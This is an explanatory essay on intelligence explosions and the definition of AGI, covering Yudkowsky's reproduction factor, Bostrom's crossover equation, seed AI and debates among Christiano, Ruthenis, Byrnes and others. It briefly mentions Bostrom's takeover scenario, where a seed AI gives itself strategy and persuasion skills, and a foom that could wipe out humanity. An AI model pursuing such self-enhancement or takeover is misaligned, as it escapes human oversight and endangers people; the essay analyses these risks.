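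The doubling took two minutes only because a small fraction of the neutrons, about 0.6 percent, came out late. If *k* had been 1.0006 counting only the neutrons released immediately, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. So *k* determines whether growth continues, but how fast it happens depends on the length of each round. If *k* were 1.1 for an AI, each round would bring 10 percent more improvement than the one before, and the gains would double in a little over seven rounds. That is about a week if a round takes a day and nearly two years if it takes three months.

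Yudkowsky warns that uranium is only a simple starting example, and that nobody understands the improvement of minds as well as Fermi understood neutrons. He then sets out three positions.

If *k* is well below 1, there is a "fizzle". The argument for this outcome is that many problems in computer science need exponentially more computing power for each equal step in performance. If improvement grows only with the logarithm of the work put in, a million units of work yields 6 units of improvement (with logarithms to base 10). Adding those 6 units to the original million yields only about 6.000003. Engineers might build an AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann and find that it wasn't worth the electricity, because the historical von Neumann had already made the easy discoveries.

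If *k* is only slightly above 1, Yudkowsky calls the result combustion. The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades as people reinvested their discoveries, and AI might gradually add to that growth. No single system would matter much beside billions of people, and growth would speed up slowly enough that they had some chance to react. He attributes roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson.

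An explosion requires *k* to be well above 1 on short timescales, so that the AI can use its gains to improve itself further without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. Yudkowsky argues for this from human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so evolution doesn't seem to have needed exponentially more effort for each gain in intelligence. People have also never been able to use scientific progress to give themselves bigger or faster brains, and an AI could. He concedes in a footnote that this version of the evolutionary argument is badly oversimplified. Another weakness is that evolution faced a different problem from a programmer's, so the effort evolution needed for a step is weak evidence of the effort a programmer would need.

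The formula for *k* doesn't refer to human intelligence. If *k* stays constant, a stupid system with a *k* of 1.2 will eventually overtake a brilliant one with a *k* of 0.8. But *k* will probably change as a system improves, because the easy improvements are made first and a more intelligent system may see opportunities that a less intelligent one missed. The level of intelligence at which *k* passes 1 could be below that of an average adult or far above that of any scientist.

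### Bostrom's equation and the crossover

Bostrom adopted the term "seed AI" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He introduced it through Turing's suggestion that programmers should build a simple "child machine" and educate it, rather than try to imitate an adult mind. Turing's child machine would keep learning with much the same architecture, but a seed AI could also improve its architecture. It would do this at first largely by trial and error and with its programmers' help, and later by understanding its own workings well enough to design new ones.

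To discuss how fast this would go, Bostrom wrote:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled design effort that goes into making the system more intelligent. This effort comes from the project's staff, the rest of the world and the system itself. Recalcitrance is the amount of effort needed to add one more unit of intelligence. Progress can therefore speed up because more effort is going in or because improvements have become easier to find.

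"Crossover" is Bostrom's name for the point beyond which the system's own actions drive most of its further improvement. In an invented example, people always contribute 90 units of work a month, while the system contributes one unit a month for each point of intelligence it has. The system starts with 10 points, and gaining another initially takes 100 units of work.

| System's intelligence | Work by people | Work by system | System's share | Monthly gain if a point always costs 100 | Monthly gain if the cost rises in proportion to intelligence |
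|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 10 | 10% | 1 point | 1 point |
| 90 | 90 | 90 | 50% | 1.8 points | 0.2 points |
| 900 | 90 | 900 | 91% | 9.9 points | 0.11 points |

The crossover comes at 90 points in both cases. If recalcitrance is constant, growth keeps getting faster because the system adds to the effort that improves it. If recalcitrance rises as fast as intelligence does, the system ends up doing nine-tenths of the work, but progress is nine times slower than when people did almost all of it. Passing the crossover is therefore not enough to cause an explosion.

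Yudkowsky had come close to the same idea in 2002. He described a period in which the AI's contribution is too small to notice, followed by one in which it takes over real work but nearly all the creativity still comes from the programmers. In the period after that, both make the same kinds of improvement, but the programmers make more of them. He left the next two periods off his list because AI researchers at the time considered the subject close to taboo, but he still described them. In one, the AI's work equals the programmers', and in the next, it exceeds theirs. Bostrom named the moment when the AI overtakes the programmers "crossover" and tied it to an equation.

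The crossover is useful because nobody has to decide whether the machine resembles an average adult or an Einstein. It depends on the share of the work that AI does, which a laboratory could in principle estimate from its own records. Several companies now try to measure how much AI contributes to their research. Because the share can rise from 10 percent to 40 to 70, it suits gradual progress better than a pass-or-fail test.

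The AI's share is hard to estimate. Lines of code are easy to count, but a thousand routine lines may matter less than one good idea about what to write. Another method is to ask how much slower progress would be without the AI. Suppose people choose all the experiments, an AI carries them out, and neither can do the other's job. Progress would stop without either one, so by this measure each deserves all the credit and the shares add up to 200 percent. A laboratory that wants to know whether it has reached the crossover has to decide how to divide the credit for joint work, and two reasonable methods can give dates years apart.

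The crossover also depends on humans in another way, because the system's share of the improvement depends on how much work people are doing. The same system could be past the crossover in a three-person company and far from it in a laboratory with a thousand researchers. It could also cross because the staff resigned, which would raise its share to 100 percent even though its intelligence might never rise again. The crossover means most when the human effort is large and continues. In that case, a system that supplies most of the improvement is at least competitive with the whole research staff combined. This is a more demanding human standard than matching any one researcher, but it covers only a single kind of work.

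### Does a seed have to be general?

A seed AI need not be an AGI if the only skill it needs is designing AI. Bostrom's AI takeover scenario starts with a seed AI that becomes better than its programmers at designing AI. It may still be poor at strategy, persuasion and much else, but it can use its skill at AI design to give itself those abilities. An AGI might also not be a seed AI, because it could be no better than the average adult at designing neural networks.

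The Alignment Forum's *Recursive Self-Improvement* explains that any sufficiently intelligent AI could improve itself, but programmers build a seed AI to gain intelligence mainly in this way. Older versions of LessWrong's entry add that self-improvement might be much harder for some architectures, including neural networks. The leading systems are now neural networks, whose inner workings emerged from training and which nobody designed for self-understanding. Such a network would not be a seed AI by Yudkowsky's definition, even if it started an intelligence explosion, because that definition depends on what the designers built the system to do. It would be one by AISafety.info's definition, which depends on what the system can start. Anyone who says that present models are already seed AI must be using something like AISafety.info's definition.

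Some writers avoid the problem by starting their account with a machine that is already general. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion*, described the explosion as a chain of events in which human-level AI leads fairly rapidly to systems far beyond humanity as a whole.

Yudkowsky believed that a seed AI would need general intelligence in practice. In the mailing-list message *Re: AI:This is how we do it* (2002), he guessed that 80 percent of the effort of building one would go into general intelligence, 10 percent into self-improvement and 10 percent into making it friendly. An AI is a complicated system of interdependent parts, he argued, and understanding itself is a special case of understanding such systems. An AI too stupid to understand other complicated systems would therefore be too stupid to understand itself. It could improve small parts for which its programmers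 had supplied a clear measure of success, but it couldn't tell whether a change to one part would make the whole more intelligent.

AI research also draws on many skills, such as programming, statistics, planning experiments and explaining results to colleagues. A system with all of these skills would already be fairly general. If it could plan a month of experiments, for example, it could probably also plan a holiday.

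Yudkowsky also wrote that general cognition might not be required "in theory", because evolution produced intelligence without being intelligent itself. That is true, but by his own distinction evolution is only weakly self-improving, since it never got better at designing. It took hundreds of millions of years to produce intelligence, and it isn't an example of a narrow system that improves its own ability to improve.

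A more convincing reply is that a system can be highly skilled at AI research without having a wide range of other abilities. Ignorance of contract law or farming would not slow its research, and people could make up for the gaps that did, at least until the crossover. So the argument from the breadth of research shows that a seed needs to be general *within AI development*, a much weaker condition than matching a human at most cognitive tasks. Such a system would probably be good at many other things too, because programming, mathematics and planning are useful nearly everywhere. It is quite possible, then, that the first seed will also be the first AGI by some definitions, but that depends on which abilities happen to occur together, and it could turn out to be false.

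Bostrom explains why general ability might seem unimportant until it starts to matter. He imagines a system that solves each problem with either a specialised technique or general reasoning, whichever gives the better answer. While its general reasoning is weak, the system never uses it, so improving it has no visible effect. Once general reasoning starts to give better answers than the specialised techniques, each further improvement immediately improves the system's results. Observers would see recalcitrance fall suddenly, even though the general reasoning had been improving steadily. A laboratory that watched only the results could conclude that they came entirely from specialised techniques, and it would be right until shortly before the takeoff.

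### Open-endedness and the introspection threshold

Researchers have more recently asked what else a self-improver might need, since existing ones often level off. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) propose that it must be *open-ended*. By their definition, what the system produces must be novel, so that an observer keeps finding later products harder to predict, and learnable, so that studying the earlier products makes the later ones easier to predict. A television showing static fails because there is nothing to learn from it, and a supercompiler fails because its output soon stops changing. Hughes and colleagues thought the ingredients for open-endedness already existed. Their definition helps explain why a good score on a fixed test is weak evidence of a seed, since a system that can only climb towards a perfect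 score can't improve once it reaches one. But it doesn't show how a system could *become* open-ended, and a system might keep producing interesting poems, say, without ever improving itself.

In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (July 2026), Zhang, Yuan and Zhang propose a threshold that depends on self-knowledge. They start from a puzzle von Neumann considered in the late 1940s. Machines usually make things simpler than themselves, whereas living creatures have offspring as complex as they are, and sometimes more so. Von Neumann concluded that there is a critical size of "complication" below which each machine builds a simpler one, and above which machines can build others that are equally or more complex. A self-reproducing machine also needs two parts, a working mechanism and a tape that describes it. The mechanism follows the description to build a new mechanism,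 then copies the tape and gives the copy to the new mechanism.

Programs can do the same thing. A *quine* is a program that prints its complete source code, and a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can obtain its own code and use it in any computation. Zhang and colleagues use this to construct a program that simulates itself inside a virtual machine to examine its own operation and select what to change. They call this capacity introspection and propose that complete and autonomous self-improvement requires it. A system below the threshold could still improve, but only partially, with outside help, or at the risk of getting worse.

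They judge that current language models have only "quasi-introspection". A model can comment on its own reasoning and sometimes monitor it, but there is no evidence that it has a full description of its own parameters or can rewrite them. Nearly all the self-improving systems they review count as weak on Yampolskiy's scale. Some change only their prompts, while others build a library of skills, adjust some of their weights or rewrite the code around the model. In one method, Self-Refine, a model criticises and revises its own answers, but the gains stop after a few rounds. Models that revise their reasoning without outside feedback often make it worse. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its own surrounding code, still depends on human-written tests to identify better versions.

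Much of this evidence comes from models from 2023 and 2024, which were far weaker than those of late 2026. It also seems to point to a different problem, which is that the systems had trouble judging their changes. A complete copy of their own code would help little with that. Zhang and colleagues prove that no general procedure can decide in every case whether a modification is an improvement. Even a system with perfect introspection would have to run experiments and know which results to believe.

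Full self-description may not be necessary either. Yampolskiy notes that a program which replaces most of its code is hardly improving "itself", and suggests thinking of it as building a different system that is better at the same goals. An AI that works as an engineer on its successor can study the current model as its human colleagues do, by reading the training code, running the model and measuring the results. Those colleagues have complete access to the weights and don't understand most of what the weights do, yet they have built a better model nearly every year. This doesn't refute Zhang and colleagues, who limit their claim to complete and autonomous self-improvement in a formal setting. But an intelligence explosion could begin with a system that understands its successor's training better than it understands itself.

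## What "the very first AGI" means: Christiano and Ruthenis, 2023

A system might start an intelligence explosion without being very general, so the claim that the first AGI will start one needs a separate argument. Nobody can assess that argument until its supporters define AGI. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop methods for training AI models on human feedback, made this point to Thane Ruthenis, who also writes about alignment, in a LessWrong discussion in early 2023.

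Christiano and Ruthenis were commenting on an interview with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Bove (2023) put Altman's worst case, "lights-out for all of us", in the headline of a Fortune article. In *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, Altman also said that the transition to AGI would be "much blurrier" and more gradual than people think. He expected wide disagreement about when to "declare victory on the AGI thing".

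In the comments under the transcript, one reader agreed that a gradual takeoff seemed more likely. Ruthenis replied that it mostly *seems* more likely, because it sounds more grown-up than the older idea that "the very first AGI we train explodes like a nuclear bomb" and kills everyone at once. Ruthenis chose the crude wording deliberately, thinking the older idea was still a serious possibility and that nothing about deep learning ruled it out.

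Christiano asked what "the very first AGI" meant and what makes a system an AGI. Without an answer, he wrote, it was hard to tell whether the claim could be true or false at all. The claim seemed less plausible to him as people built more and more general systems that persistently failed to explode, but its plausibility fell only gradually because its meaning was so unclear.

Christiano's own account doesn't rely on the word AGI. He expected AI to get gradually better at research and development, partly by helping people and partly by replacing them, and thought the important question was how long it would take to get from one milestone to another. AI reaches the first milestone when its help speeds up progress by more than doubling the speed of human labour would. For example, if doubling everyone's speed would make progress only 1.5 times as fast, because experiments and factories would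 still run at their old pace, AI would pass the milestone once its help made progress more than 1.5 times as fast. The second milestone is a Dyson sphere, a structure around a star that captures its energy. Christiano thought plausible views of the gap ranged from two months to 20 years, and his own guess was two to eight years.

Going from that first milestone to a Dyson sphere in two months would be an explosion, so Christiano wasn't ruling one out, but he doubted that it had to begin with a particular machine, the first AGI. His forecast could also be shown to be wrong if someone can measure how much AI speeds up research, which laboratories have since tried to do.

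Ruthenis did think there was such a machine, arguing that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it. Ruthenis compared general intelligence to Turing-completeness, the ability to run any program given enough time and memory. A system that falls just short of Turing-completeness is far more limited. Likewise, an AGI would have all the abilities it needs to build any other ability from scratch, and a system just below that level would be different in kind.

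Christiano pointed out that humans are "universal" only in a modest sense. They can think of new strategies, try them and keep what works, but they got most of their strategies through long trial and error and by copying one another. He asked whether a language model that could do the same by reasoning in text would be an AGI and, if so, whether its failure to explode in capability would count against Ruthenis's view. He also asked how Ruthenis knew that text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the time, wasn't already an AGI when somebody gave it an open-ended goal and let it delegate work to copies of itself. Christiano thought that model could probably be used to build an AGI in Ruthenis's sense, though it would cost more than it was worth.

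### The board-game test

Ruthenis proposed testing a model on a board game it has never seen, about as complex as chess, with the rules explained in words and perhaps pictures. Ruthenis predicted that a system that isn't yet an AGI will play worse than an average human who is also new to the game. Ruthenis's view would be false if a system passed the test and then didn't explode in capability, provided its developers hadn't deliberately trained it to be short-sighted.

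The human in this test is an ordinary beginner. Good and Chalmers predicted an intelligence explosion only from a machine that surpassed the best human, whereas Ruthenis was ready to predict one from a machine that could match an average person at learning a game. Ruthenis's theory is that all humans have the same general ability, and that a machine with that ability could acquire the rest.

Ruthenis then took back much of the offer. The game would have to be different enough from every known game that a model couldn't get by on what it had already learned, and nobody knows how to measure "different enough". Ruthenis did not expect to be confident in any such measure. Inventing a new scientific field without human guidance, as a step towards some other goal, would be sufficient proof of AGI, but Ruthenis called that "obviously an overly high bar". Ruthenis thought the best hope was to define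 general intelligence mathematically and look for it inside the model.

Ruthenis also admitted being unlikely ever to think that a language model had met the minimal standard for AGI without exploding. This candid answer to Christiano's question concedes a lot, because Ruthenis had named an observation that would refute the claim and then predicted that the observation, if it came, would not be convincing.

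### A claim that nothing could refute

Suppose "AGI" means a machine that starts an intelligence explosion. "The first AGI will explode" then means that the first machine to explode will explode. This is true by definition, even if no machine ever explodes, so it can't help an engineer predict whether next month's model will explode. She learns only that the model will explode if it is an AGI, and she can't tell whether it is an AGI without knowing whether it will explode.

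The definition is harmless. "Seed AGI" works the same way, and it is useful to have a name for whatever could start an explosion. But people go wrong when they argue from two definitions at once. Suppose a company promises AGI by 2028, meaning software that does most office work as well as an average employee. A worried reader remembers that AGI explodes by definition, and so expects an explosion in 2028. Both premises may be true, but they are about different machines. A complacent reader can make the same mistake in reverse, reasoning that there has been no explosion, so there is no AGI, so office jobs are safe.

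The claim can be false if the test for AGI doesn't depend on whether the machine explodes. Under the board-game test, the claim is that any machine able to learn an unfamiliar game as well as a human beginner will explode, so a single machine that learned the game and didn't explode would refute it. The claim also needs to specify a deadline and how much computing power the machine gets, because otherwise its supporters can always say that the machine hasn't exploded yet.

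They can also reply, sometimes fairly, that the machine wasn't a real AGI. A commenter on Ruthenis's *A Bear Case* (2025) recalls that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter once thought playing chess well would take general intelligence. After Deep Blue, people could reasonably conclude that chess was a bad test, since a program that couldn't play checkers had passed it. Similarly, passing the board-game test would mean little if the developers later found thousands of matches of the "unfamiliar" game in the model's training data.

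In both cases there is evidence against the machine that has nothing to do with explosions. But if a machine learns one new game after another, nobody can find anything suspicious in its training data, and the only objection is that it hasn't exploded, then anyone who still denies that it is an AGI has gone back to the circular definition. One way to catch this would be to have judges decide whether a machine is an AGI before they know whether it exploded. If they can't decide without knowing, they are defining AGI by explosion, even if they also talk about games or creativity.

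Even fair reclassifications should lower confidence if they keep happening. To illustrate how Christiano's gradual loss of belief might work, suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI's abilities will explode when it reaches one of ten levels, each equally likely. After AI has passed five levels without this happening, they should put the chance that such a threshold exists at one in three, and after nine, at one in eleven. But someone who was sure from the start that any threshold would be at the tenth level has no reason to change their mind until AI gets there.

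Ruthenis was close to that second position, and described three ways the argument might end. Researchers might develop tools that show directly whether a model has general intelligence, an AGI might kill everyone first, or AI might gradually improve until it could invent scientific fields. Gradual progress would change Ruthenis's mind only if it went that far. This position is consistent, but it means that none of the harmless systems built in the meantime is evidence for or against the theory.

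### General intelligence as a structure

Ruthenis set out the full theory later in 2023, in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*. It describes general intelligence as a component of a mind that can quickly work out good methods for an unfamiliar environment without much trial and error. It argues that language models lack this component and have only an enormous stock of ready-made methods. For example, if a prompt states that the nonsense word "vulpnftj" equals −1 and asks for 3 plus vulpnftj, a model answers 2. Ruthenis attributes this to a general method for variables, with a slot for the name, and thinks the model does everything else in a similar way, with more abstract methods and bigger slots.

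On this view, the board-game test is nearly useless. Ruthenis wrote that a model's ability to play a new game "doesn't prove much", because the game might be close to a couple of games the model already knows. A model that passed the test today would therefore not settle the argument with Christiano.

The essay also says that AGI need not lead to an explosion. A "weak" AGI might have the general component but devote little computing power to it and seldom use it to make decisions, so it would behave much like earlier systems. Similarly, *Homo sapiens* had a modern brain for thousands of years before starting civilisation. Ruthenis nevertheless expected the first AGI to be powerful almost from the beginning, because developers would be training it with far more computing power than general intelligence needs.

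In a comment on Zvi Mowshowitz's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), Ruthenis granted that language models might automate AI research, set off an explosion in software and produce a model able to wipe out humanity. Ruthenis gave this group of outcomes a probability of about 20 percent, but added that the resulting system "will still not be an AGI".

The reason is that Ruthenis defines AGI by what goes on inside it. A vast flowchart could, in principle, list what a generally intelligent being would do next after every possible series of observations. It would behave exactly like an AGI, but it would only be looking up answers. No one could build it, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰⁰ possible 100-word messages, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A smaller flowchart would have to approximate the full one, and the approximation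 would get rapidly worse as the flowchart shrank. Ruthenis thinks of language models as approximations of this sort, which might or might not be good enough to be dangerous.

Ruthenis's mature view isn't circular, because it allows that an AGI might not undergo an intelligence explosion for a while and that something other than an AGI might undergo one. But this makes the arrival of AGI in this sense a poor signal of when an explosion is coming. Ruthenis accepts that policy should be much the same whether the dangerous system is a real general intelligence or a good imitation.

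### Is there a threshold?

The first reply to the 2023 essay asked what Ruthenis would expect to see if there were no sharp threshold of generality. It also used the essay's analogy with computers against it. Turing-completeness is a very low threshold, which a machine with a single type of instruction can pass, and there is no higher threshold of that kind. The reply suggested that general intelligence may be similar, and that the simple neural networks of 1995 may have already passed its threshold.

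This is a serious problem for the analogy. Computers have been Turing-complete, apart from their limited memory, since the 1940s, and nearly everything that makes them useful came later, from faster chips and better programs. So even if universality is all-or-nothing, a machine's useful abilities can grow gradually before and after it becomes universal.

Ruthenis answered that without a threshold, animals would have much more varied kinds of intelligence and people would find the world harder to understand. We might see octopuses carry out long series of actions that benefited them and be fundamentally unable to work out why. But people can always make sense of what animals do. This is some evidence that human understanding is very general, although people may not notice behaviour they can't understand. It doesn't show that a machine would improve suddenly once it became equally general,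 or help anyone recognise that machine.

*A Bear Case* predicts that successors to GPT-4.5 will bring small conveniences and "meaningless benchmark jumps", and that language models will end up as useful tools with no seed of generality in them. But Ruthenis says that if AI solves mathematics, the rest of the predictions might be invalid. In August 2026 the evidence could still fit this picture. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) classed AI's advances as either counterexamples to statements that people had been trying to prove or new applications of known techniques. Yet one of these advances was an OpenAI model's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, a famous 80-year-old problem in geometry. It is hard to call that a meaningless benchmark jump, but it is only one result, and Ruthenis hadn't said how much of mathematics AI would have to solve.

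### Byrnes: a machine that can work it out for itself

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, defines "real AGI" in a way that is easier to test. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) he contrasts three views of how AI might take on a new kind of job, such as industrial design. Many economists assume that people will have to adapt the AI to the job. Researchers who expect language models to become AGI think that other AIs will adapt it. Byrnes thinks nobody will have to, because a real AGI "can just figure it out". Eight billion people share roughly one brain design, and a person who wants to pilot an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot can learn to within a few hours, without anyone having to breed a new subspecies of human for the task.

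Byrnes takes the brain as proof that such an algorithm is possible. The brain's design has to fit into a fairly small genome, and it didn't change very much after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, yet humans went on to invent farming, science and rockets. He concludes that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core", which language models lack and researchers have yet to find. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026) describes several leading researchers who also think something basic is missing and have left big AI companies to look for it, but it notes that there is little hard evidence that scaling up language models is about to stop working.

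One test of whether Byrnes's AGI had arrived would be to give a system a job that nobody had prepared it for, forbid anyone to adapt it, and see whether it became competent about as quickly as a person. Byrnes's own example is harder. He wrote that existing AI was nowhere near able to write a business plan, found a company and build it up to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human intervention. Other writers complain that hardly any human can do this either. But neither test depends on an explosion, so the claim that a machine of this kind would explode could turn out to be false.

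Byrnes calls this "foom", a jump from unimpressive to superintelligent AI within days, weeks or perhaps months. He doesn't think it requires recursive self-improvement. He guesses that once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, getting it to superintelligence will take between zero and 30 person-years of further work, whereas *AI 2027* allows millions. He also guesses that a single gaming graphics card could be enough to train it to human level.

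The existence of the brain supports only part of this. It shows that some physical system can learn nearly any job without redesign, but not that language models can't. Byrnes states that belief without arguing for it, adding that everyone will find out quite soon. The brain also doesn't show that the step from human ability to superintelligence is short, since people have had the algorithm for tens of thousands of years without becoming superintelligent. He would answer that engineers can copy, speed up and enlarge a machine, which they can't do to a brain. This is a good reason to expect machines to go beyond people, but 30 person-years is still a guess. If the guess is right, there may be hardly any time between the first promising result and superintelligence to run the tests.

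Byrnes considers the objection that if a much better kind of AI were possible, somebody would have found it already. He replies that even simple ideas, like wheels on suitcases, sometimes take a long time to find, and that nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis despite the fame and million-dollar prize on offer. AI's mathematical results of 2026 don't weaken his point about slow discoveries, but they make another of his predictions less convincing. He expected language models to help find the new kind of AI only as one more research tool, comparable to Google, but the 2026 results include the disproof of a famous conjecture.

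*New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that needing a new kind of AI doesn't mean AGI is far away. It uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. In one common form, if the last breakthrough was *a* years ago, the chance of waiting more than *t* further years for the next one is *a*/(*a* + *t*). The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was nine years old, so the chance of an equally important advance within three years was 1 − 9/12, or 25 percent. For an advance as big as modern deep learning, then 16 years old, the chance reaches 25 percent after a little over five years. These numbers are very rough, because the rule uses only the age of the last breakthrough, but they are enough to show that a real AGI could come soon even if today's systems don't qualify.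 Byrnes himself guessed five to 25 years.

### Benson-Tilsen: where an idea comes from

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who also expects AGI to need new ideas, defines it as something that has very large effects on the world in the same sort of way humanity has. People learned how to figure things out, used that ability to learn much more, and then built powerful devices with what they had learned. He says other AI could be as dangerous. For example, a fairly narrow program that found a way to manufacture things atom by atom might kill everyone without being an AGI in his sense.

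This definition isn't circular either, because it depends on the route as well as the size of the effects. But since it includes very large effects, the most obvious evidence would come too late to be a warning. An earlier sign would have to show that a system was on the route while it was still near the start.

Benson-Tilsen offers one in a written debate with the AI researcher Abram Demski, *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025). He says the question about AGI is whether a system can gain ideas "originarily", by originating them instead of copying them. For example, small children mostly work out for themselves what a chair is, and then attach the word "chair" to the idea. The idea doesn't have to be new to the world, since someone who independently reinvents the wheel has still originated it.

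So the finished product can't settle the matter. Two systems could write the same proof, one by working out the central idea and the other by adapting it from an obscure paper in its training data. To tell them apart, an examiner would have to know what was in each system's training data. One method is to train a model only on what people knew up to some date and check whether it can make the discoveries of the following years. Ruthenis sees a problem whether that period is short or long. Over a short period, the model may only have to combine two known ideas from distant fields, which it can do more easily than people because no person has read everything. Over a period as long as 1940 to 2020, it would have to make discoveries that most humans never could. There may be a suitable period in between, but nobody knows how to choose it.

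Demski agreed that the models of the time did badly on new problems. They could explain category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, as well as a good textbook, but made basic mistakes when asked to apply it in a slightly unusual way. But he thought researchers could fix such weaknesses one at a time, with as many attempts as they liked. He also thought they wouldn't have to fix them all, because models that still lacked some human abilities could take over the search for fixes, as long as they kept improving at the skills an intelligence explosion requires.

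If Demski is right, AI could start an intelligence explosion while Benson-Tilsen was still right that it was not an AGI. They could then agree on all the facts and disagree only about what to call it. Their substantive disagreement is over whether AI research can get that far without originary ideas, and experiments on AI research can provide some evidence about this without a definition of AGI.

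### Herd: understanding as an activity

In *Sapience, understanding, and "AGI"* (2023), Seth Herd thinks the term "AGI" is too muddled to fix, because people now use it for systems with and without goals, self-awareness and the ability to learn new concepts. Herd proposes "sapience" for the more dangerous kind. The core of sapience is active understanding. For example, someone who has just heard of the platypus might imagine one swimming, notice that they don't know how big it is, and find it odd that a furry animal lays eggs. They then ask questions or change their assumptions until the picture fits the rest of what they know. Herd argues that a system that can do this for any subject can also do it for its own thinking, and so can teach itself new abilities.

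This account is the easiest of the three to test early. An examiner could describe an invented animal, include a contradiction, and watch whether the system notices it, asks about it and corrects its later answers. Herd thought language models already had most of the necessary parts, and that GPT-5 or GPT-6 might manage it with a better memory and added structure to organise their reasoning. The essay also suggests that a jump in capabilities might follow, a prediction that could turn out false.

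It is hard to say how much active understanding is enough. Coding agents already write a program, test it, read the error messages and revise their assumptions about what went wrong. If this counts as sapience, AI has reached it in at least one field without an explosion. If it doesn't count because it is confined to programming, the examiner has to decide how many other fields a system must master, and how well.

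## The best human minds or the average person: the dispute over the AGI standard

People vary widely in how well they learn unfamiliar jobs, originate ideas and spot contradictions, so tests of these abilities don't settle how well a machine must do to count as an AGI. In a July 2025 argument about this on LessWrong, one user complained that many definitions of AGI exclude most of humanity. Another replied that a definition that includes most of humanity is useless, because most people can't do the interesting things that humanity does.

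The complaint supports the minimal standard, which requires an AGI to reason across many subjects about as well as an ordinary person. The reply supports the human-competitive standard, which requires an AGI to compete with the best human minds.

### A ladder of five names

Read literally, "able to do anything a human can do" requires a machine to do what Einstein, the best novelists and the best chess players have done, even though the phrase sounds like an ordinary level of ability. The user who complained thought that this misleads people by accident. Commentators present AGI as the point when machines match people, then call it distant because machines can't yet do things that almost no person can do either. Nobody is world-class at everything, so every human would fail a strict version of the test.

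Byrnes was one of the people the user criticized. The user liked his idea that an AGI can figure things out for itself, but thought he wanted it to do so at the level of a genius. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Byrnes, 2024) had already given the example of an AI that founds a company with seed capital, and most people who tried this would probably lose the money.

The user proposed five grades instead of one demanding standard. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.

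| Name | What the machine can do |
|---|---|
| Baby AGI | Solve new problems at a level well inside the human range, even if below average |
| Weak AGI | Reason as well as an average person, though it may lack long-term memory, perception or the ability to learn on the job |
| Strong AGI | Do everything the average person can do on a computer |
| Weak ASI | Match the best humans |
| Strong ASI | Far surpass the best humans |

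The user thought baby AGI had already arrived, either with GPT-4 or, slightly more likely, with one of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Weak AGI seemed nearly here.

The ladder has a large gap between strong AGI and weak ASI. Accountants, programmers and translators can do things on a computer that the average person can't, but few of them are among the best minds alive. A machine that met METR's standard of expert performance at almost all non-physical work would be well above strong AGI but might still fall short of weak ASI.

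Another user partly filled the gap by suggesting that the machine be compared with a median person who has had a month of training. Most people in the world don't know the rules of chess, but the user thought it would be odd to call a machine an AGI if it couldn't play a passable game. The user who proposed the ladder largely agreed, but preferred "appropriate" training to a fixed month and wanted to allow the machine the same training.

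Counting what the median adult could do after training makes the minimal standard much harder to meet, and how much harder depends on how long the training lasts. A month might turn that adult into a weak chess player or a usable call-centre worker, while five years might produce an accountant. If five years is "appropriate", the minimal standard covers much of the work in the economy, and the two sides are much closer than they sound. No amount of training would turn most people into Einstein, however, so the two sides still disagree about work that takes rare talent as well as study.

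### Which achievements need exceptional people?

The factual claim that most people can't do the interesting things confuses talent with training. If an economy had 500 equally common occupations, and everyone were equally talented but trained for only one, 99.8 percent of people would be unable to do a given job. Most people can't land an aeroplane or design a sewer, but that doesn't show that pilots and sewer engineers have exceptional minds.

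Some achievements probably do need exceptional minds. It's hard to believe that a median physicist of 1915 would have produced general relativity after a few more years of study. But farming and writing, as far as anyone can tell, developed through many small improvements that people copied from one another, and they changed the world at least as much as relativity did. So the claim about exceptional people is convincing for theoretical physics but much weaker for human progress as a whole.

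Even if a machine as good as the best scientists would matter far more than one as good as an average adult, that also wouldn't settle what "AGI" should mean. It would be a reason to watch for such a machine, prepare for it and give it a name, but the name could be something other than "AGI".

### What "humans can do" includes

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with Legg and shared a Nobel Prize for predicting protein structures, is the best-known defender of the demanding standard. In *Inside Google DeepMind’s AI Strategy*, Kantrowitz asked him at Davos in January 2026 about Altman's wish for everyone to agree that AI had already passed AGI and was moving on to superintelligence. Hassabis answered "absolutely not" and said that nobody should turn AGI into a marketing term.

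Hassabis defined an AGI as a system that can exhibit all the cognitive capabilities humans can, "and I mean all". It would have to come up with a breakthrough conjecture as well as prove one, and invent a new theory of physics as Einstein did. In art, it would have to create a new genre, as Picasso or Mozart did, rather than a pastiche of existing work. He also included physical intelligence, including the bodily control of elite athletes. He thought the systems of the time were nowhere near this.

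Kantrowitz suggested that most people would call such a machine a superintelligence. Hassabis disagreed, because individual humans have done all these things. He reserves the word "superintelligence" for abilities that no human brain has, such as thinking in 14 dimensions or taking in data directly from weather satellites.

In normal English, "humans can" may mean that a few people can do something or that nearly everyone can. "Humans can run a mile in under four minutes" is true although hardly anyone can, while "humans can talk" describes nearly everyone. Hassabis reads the definition of AGI in the first sense, and his opponents read it in the second.

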